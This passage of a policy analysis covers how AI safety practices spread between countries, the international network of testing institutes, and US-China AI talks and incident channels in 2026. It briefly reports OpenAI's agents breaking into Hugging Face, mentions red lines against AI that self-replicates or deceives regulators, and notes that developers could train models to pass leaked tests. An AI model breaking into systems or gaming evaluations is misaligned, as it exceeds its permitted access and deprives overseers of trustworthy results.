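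Personal contacts matter less for the other two practices. Stanford published DPO for anyone to use, and developers had enough commercial reason to adopt it. Shanghai AI Lab could have downloaded Inspect without speaking to anyone in London, though its researchers may well have heard of it through colleagues. Mistral had easy access to the Western research community and signed at Seoul, yet it published no framework in time for METR's list. Personal contact is evidently not enough to make a company accept a burdensome rule. It probably helps most when a company is already willing to act but does not know how, or wants to hear from someone it trusts that the rule is workable.

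### How far tracing can establish a cause

Dates can rule out some explanations. The October visit cannot have caused anything that OpenAI did in September, and the December 2024 pledge cannot have come from a Chinese framework written in 2025. A distinctive shared detail is stronger evidence that one practice came from another than similar wording is, since two similarly worded pledges may both draw on a third document or on common ideas about risk management. Shanghai AI Lab named Inspect and described the settings it used, so that part of its method clearly came from Inspect.

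Even when it is certain how a practice spread, it is unclear what would have happened without that route. If Britain had never released Inspect, the Shanghai researchers could have adapted OpenCompass or used another agent platform, perhaps a few months later. DPO seems to have saved developers time and computing power, but they were already training models on preferences without it. An intermediary's influence is even harder to isolate. Z.AI had signed the Seoul commitments more than two years before it wrote guidance with Concordia, so the company may have sought help because it already wanted to act.

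All three practices also spread at least somewhat, so they are a biased sample. By contrast, a proposed contract for Anthropic and OpenAI to test each other's models reached the lawyers but went no further. It carried commercial and legal burdens, and it failed even though the two companies had plenty of personal contacts. This supports the view that such burdens matter more than personal contacts, but many other failed practices have probably left no public record.

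An interruption in contact would be a better test. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but not Shanghai AI Lab, on a trade blacklist. The listing did not forbid all scientific exchange, though AI Frontiers expected it to discourage some. If personal contacts drive the spread of safety practices, the Beijing academy should since have fallen behind Shanghai AI Lab in adopting foreign methods that require advice or cooperation. The two laboratories should still use much the same evaluation software if free tools are enough.

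## The record of international coordination

Researchers can carry a safety method abroad without asking anyone, but an agreement between governments works only if somebody on each side has the power to keep it. The bodies that meet foreign counterparts to discuss AI safety have very unequal powers:

| Body | What it could offer another country | Whose help it would need to do more |
|---|---|---|
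| CAISI, United States | Test results and methods | The White House, and developers for access to closed models |
| AI Security Institute, United Kingdom | Test results, methods and free software | Developers, and sometimes the US government |
| AI Office, European Union | Action against a dangerous model on sale in the EU | Member states, for a treaty |
| TC260's AI safety group, China | A standard that matches a foreign one | Regulators, to make companies follow it |
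| China AI Safety and Development Association | Meetings with Chinese experts | Its members, for tests, and ministries, for decisions |

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on talks between the United States and China, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test a model are seldom the people who can give orders about it. The Chinese foreign ministry, for example, can negotiate broad principles but lacks the rank to direct the planning commission, the internet regulator or the army. In Washington the Treasury leads the talks, although it has little history in AI and its secretary, Scott Bessent, has only a small staff.

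Asia Society accepts that mistrust and competition remain fundamental, but argues that even leaders who want to cooperate may end up with a channel for talking and no process for getting anything done. If so, countries with similar institutes should find it much easier to work together.

### The network of institutes

An international network of AI safety institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety", a word the Trump administration dislikes, and describes the members' joint work fairly well.

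In their first joint test, American, British and Singaporean staff examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, hallucination and multilingual ability. They found that small differences in how each team ran a test could change the result. A larger exercise in 2025, led by Singapore, tested two models in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and were especially weak against jailbreaks. A third exercise extended the testing to agents and covered fraud, leaks of private information and hacking.

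These findings are useful, especially for countries where few people talk to chatbots in English. They also required very little of the members. The models in the first two exercises had open weights, so nobody had to persuade a company to provide access, and no government promised to act on the results.

Having similar institutes has not protected members from political interference either. The British institute and CAISI were both in the network when a White House hold reportedly interrupted Britain's early access to American models in September 2026.

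China does not belong to the network. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, but not the governments' statement at the Seoul summit the following year. Rivalry explains China's absence from the network better than institutional design does. China had no obvious national institute when the network began, but Kenya joined without one, and Australia joined a year before it announced its own. The China AI Safety and Development Association, some of whose members test models, has also been available as a counterpart since February 2025. According to Asia Society, American officials, including those at CAISI, have still not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

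### Scientists without negotiating powers

The *International AI Safety Report* largely avoids the problem of counterparts because it requires almost no commitments from governments. They nominate advisers, and independent scientists led by Yoshua Bengio decide what to write. The first full edition, published in January 2025, had advisers from 30 countries, including the United States and China.

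Governments approve the summary of each Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report line by line. This is slow, but it makes the summary harder for them to dismiss later. Governments don't have to accept anything in the International AI Safety Report. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed to Time magazine, although the scientists had produced it in much the same way as before.

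The United Nations now has its own forty-member scientific panel on AI. Two members are Chinese: Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba Cloud, and Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *AI Safety in China #26* quotes the American objection that the panel was "a significant overreach of the UN mandate and competence". China wants the UN to be the main forum for AI governance, so in this case the two governments disagree about the forum itself.

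Unofficial meetings have been more substantive than official ones. Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At their 2024 meeting in Beijing, they proposed red lines, including bans on AI systems that replicate themselves autonomously or deceive regulators. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua have signed statements from these dialogues. The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI used red lines in their 2025 framework, which offers guidance to companies. They may have taken the idea from the scientists' statement or from elsewhere.

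A separate series of talks between Tsinghua and Brookings, an American think tank, focuses on AI and national security. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the talks' survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust", because both sides think AI could accidentally escalate a conflict. Participants can try out ideas before their governments have settled positions.

The Singapore Consensus is closer to a research plan. Its first edition, in 2025, identified safety research that even competitors would gain from sharing, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information. Scientists can agree on such a list because none of them has to hand over a model, a budget or a secret. The list may still save time if governments later decide to cooperate.

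### The United States and China in 2026

The United States and China first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. According to Asia Society, however, generalists from the White House and the State Department ran the American side, and technical expertise was lacking. If Carnegie is right, China was mainly interested in chips, and better-qualified delegates would not have changed that.

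The only concrete result of that period came in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump took office.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Bessent called talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes him as saying that the protocol would cover best practices and keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Both governments want to keep powerful models from such actors, which is a narrower aim than preventing loss of control.

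The first session took place in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry intends to follow it up through the same trade mechanism. Putting AI on the agenda of Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng has practical advantages, because they have authority from their leaders and meet often. But their officials mostly know about tariffs and finance, and a quarrel over either could hold up a discussion of biological weapons. In *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that unrelated disputes derailed some earlier talks and that others turned into exchanges of grievances.

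Xi then visited Washington on 24 and 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement. But both governments soon announced, in nearly identical sentences, that they had established a dialogue on risks and benefits, would hold another exchange in or by November, and would set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other (reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

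The White House said that Trump and Xi had decided to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government's English statement still used "AI".

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" at their next meeting, in Shenzhen (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the summit, he instead emphasised an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The story doesn't mention an exchange of testing methods. Officials may have exchanged some privately, but there is no public sign of it yet.

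The incident channel is also still more an intention than a working system. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement saying who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Governments are rarely the first to know about an AI incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the best evidence was in OpenAI's own logs. For an alert to reach Beijing in a similar case, OpenAI would have to recognise the danger and tell a federal official, who would then have to decide it was serious enough to report to a rival. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would be little help if an agent were spreading between computers, and those reports go to the state government. In Beijing, whoever received the alert would need to reach cloud companies and developers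 quickly, which the Chinese government is probably better placed to do.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) recommends better information-sharing between companies and governments, as well as diplomatic back-channels and networks of experts. The nuclear hotlines of the Cold War are only a partial model, because they connected leaders who controlled the weapons, and an AI incident is likely to begin on computers that neither Trump nor Xi runs.

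### What mutual recognition would take

Accepting each other's test results would be a bigger step for countries than exchanging methods. At the first meeting of TC260's AI safety group in March 2026, its chair, Zhou Bowen, suggested exploring "mutual international recognition of evaluation results", according to *AI Safety in China #26*. A model that had passed a test in Shanghai would then not need to take the same test in London or Washington.

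Governments already help laboratories get their test results for many products accepted abroad. NIST's laboratory accreditation programme and its Chinese equivalent both belong to an international arrangement for this purpose, so a manufacturer can often have a product tested once instead of twice. The Common Criteria arrangement for computer security is less encouraging. Its members accept each other's certificates for products such as firewalls, but mostly only at the less demanding levels of testing, and China is not a member.

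Recognition would also bring AI companies fewer benefits than it brings manufacturers. American law does not require a safety test before a Chinese open-weight model reaches American users, so a Chinese certificate would not replace any American test. China requires assessments of public chatbots, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs there. For now, recognition would mainly benefit governments that want reliable information about foreign models, which is a weaker incentive than market access.

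If governments wanted it anyway, they would first need shared tests. The network's first exercise showed that the way a team runs a test affects the score, so the testers would have to agree on the questions, the instructions given to the model, the tools it could use, the number of attempts and the rules for marking answers. They would also have to agree on how large a difference in scores to tolerate. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and two laboratories each send it 100 different ones. Chance alone would make their scores differ by ten points or more about one time in ten, so a small gap would not prove that either laboratory had made a mistake or cheated.

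It is harder to get each government to trust the other's testers. CAICT belongs to a ministry that promotes the industry it tests. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China. According to Asia Society, officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publication of its model evaluations, and its link to sometimes politicised assessments of Chinese models makes it an awkward diplomatic partner. Neither government has much reason to accept a reassuring result from the other's tester without checking it. Each would be more likely to believe the other's tester when it reported an alarming result about a model from its own country, because it would have no obvious motive to invent one.

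Checking another country's safety tests requires access to the models, and China has much less access than the United States. CAISI can download Kimi K3 and repeat any Chinese test, so it has little need to rely on China's reported results. Chinese testers can use closed American models only as ordinary customers do, if they can get an account. Chinese researchers argue that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system. Asia Society points out that people in Washington can easily hear this as a request for American technology. China would therefore gain more from access than the United States, which would also take the greater risk.

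Secrecy also limits how much countries can share their tests. A good set of questions about pathogens or hacking may reveal what the testers know, and a developer that obtains the questions can train its model to pass. The American test used to decide which models count as "covered" is classified, so NSA staff could not share it with TC260.

The two countries may be able to solve part of this problem without much trust. Each could test the same open-weight model with its own secret questions and send its encrypted scores to a neutral institute, perhaps Singapore's, which would release the keys once it had both sets. Neither country could adjust its scores to match the other's, and neither would have to reveal its questions. If one found the model safe and the other dangerous, they would know that at least one test needed work. This would fall well short of recognition, but it would give each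 country some evidence about whether the other's testers were competent.

### Subjects that rivals can share

Siddiqui, a researcher at the Safe AI Forum, and seven colleagues looked for AI topics that the United States and China could discuss most easily. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 American and Chinese documents in their original languages, including laws, official policies and company papers. The researchers marked each passage that dealt with a type of risk or a way of governing AI, then rated the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Overlap was strong, for example, on the need to tell users how a system works.

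Leaving out international declarations was a good choice because governments are more likely to mean what they tell their own officials and companies. But the documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and much of the American material came from an executive order that Trump has since revoked. The ratings also depend on judgement. Two researchers rated the overlap independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team did not calculate how often different readers marked the same passage the same way. Two governments can also both call for "reliable" AI while wanting very different things from it.

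Joint research may be unsafe even on subjects where rivals agree. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give somebody an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols look most suitable for cooperation. Verification methods are ways to check that a country or company is keeping a promise about AI. A protocol might specify how to isolate a dangerous test from the internet, which each country would want the other to do correctly.

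The American and Chinese governments both list the dangers of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in official documents, and neither wants terrorists to have such weapons. Asia Society thinks this may be the easiest subject for an early technical exchange. Hacking would be harder, because American officials accuse China of attacking critical infrastructure and stealing from AI companies. But the American staff who know most about nuclear risks from AI work under strict secrecy. Since 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting.

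The agency and Anthropic, however, developed a classifier that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and they are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. They could perhaps give Chinese developers a general description of how to build such a classifier while keeping the questions secret. A Chinese developer would still need its own nuclear experts to write the examples.

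### Bureaucracy, rivalry and political will

The talks between the United States and China fit part of Asia Society's argument. The clearest agreements, on nuclear weapons in 2024 and military operations in 2026, concern people the two presidents already command, and neither president needed a testing institute to make them. Officials have made less visible progress on testing and incident alerts, which depend on private companies and on agencies that have not settled who is responsible.

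Both presidents command their armed forces, but their military promises are still not easy to verify, because neither government has to let the other inspect its weapons software. The missing bureaucracy may simply be less of an obstacle when an agreement requires no verification.

Rivalry between the United States and China explains other events better. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who thought the restrictions would test the improvement in relations. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the summit to oppose global regulation of AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety. An American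 agency could not sign rules that the president rejects, however well the agency was designed.

The two countries also want different things from an agreement. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for one that would place some constraints on China's AI development and only "modest constraints" on American abilities, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Asia Times reports that some Chinese commentators think Washington asked for talks because it feared losing the race, and expect it to tighten its controls anyway.

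The history of China's climate policy suggests how political will can change. In the 1980s and 1990s, peak electricity demand in China often exceeded supply by 10 to 20%, and officials worried that promises to cut emissions would hold back growth. Some commentators described climate change as a "low-carbon conspiracy" to keep China poor. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) traces the turning point to a four-year study by twelve government agencies. The study, published in 2006, found that climate change was already threatening China's food supply and ecosystems. By 2011, clean technology was a central part of the national five-year plan.

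Chan argues that Chinese leaders will take large-scale AI risks more seriously if they see them as a danger to China, and less seriously if safety looks like a foreign demand. A Chinese study of how AI could damage China's hospitals, banks or power grid might therefore do more to persuade them than another round of diplomacy. Chinese officials already have some of the knowledge needed for such a study, since CAICT has announced tests for AI in energy, finance and transport.

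The comparison has limits. In 2007, a year after the study appeared, President Hu Jintao still argued that rich countries should cut their emissions first and that growth was the priority for developing ones. The change of mind at home did not quickly lead China to make concessions abroad. Clean technology also gave China new export industries and reduced its need for imported oil. Chan replies that energy security cannot explain why China tries to use less coal, which it has in abundance. This is a fair point, but solar panels still made money, unlike tests for loss of control. And if an equivalent study of AI took four years, developers would release several generations of models before it appeared.

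The climate case also makes it harder to separate political will from institutional structure. China's leaders needed twelve agencies capable of studying climate change before they could be persuaded by the findings. In the United States the obstacle may instead be political will, because the government has had capable testers for years but its president is reluctant to act internationally on what they find.

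Britain will try to change some minds on AI coordination when it takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. At a UN meeting in September, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered to act as an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. A few hours earlier, Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to restrain the technology. In November, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", whose main elements are human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

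The G20 has one clear advantage over the network of institutes because China belongs to it. It can also get the United States and China to sign the same document. According to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China stand on AI safety*, both signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at a G20 meeting shortly before their September talks. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce what it agrees. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by Chatham House, thinks Britain can lead on preventing loss of control but needs the support of the United States and China.

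Human intervention is probably the easiest of the compact's three elements to agree on, because Trump and Xi have already accepted a military version. Incident reporting could build on their channel. Independent checks would be much harder, because they raise the same problems of access and secrecy as mutual recognition. Britain could drop the checks to win American support, or keep them and settle for a smaller group that might include the EU. The smaller group could agree on more, but most frontier developers would be outside its territory.

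Britain has also chosen to wait before legislating at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants common international safeguards first, despite pressure from Parliament. Waiting avoids rules that might soon conflict with a global standard, but Burnham will be asking other governments to accept independent checks that British law does not yet require.

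Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament on 27 November that the government would publish its G20 priorities after the Miami summit in December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again. Whatever they decide, Britain could invite the Shanghai AI Lab or CAICT to join the network's next test of an open-weight model. That would require no treaty and no access to an American company's secrets. If the United States still refused, the lack of a suitable Chinese counterpart would not easily explain the refusal.
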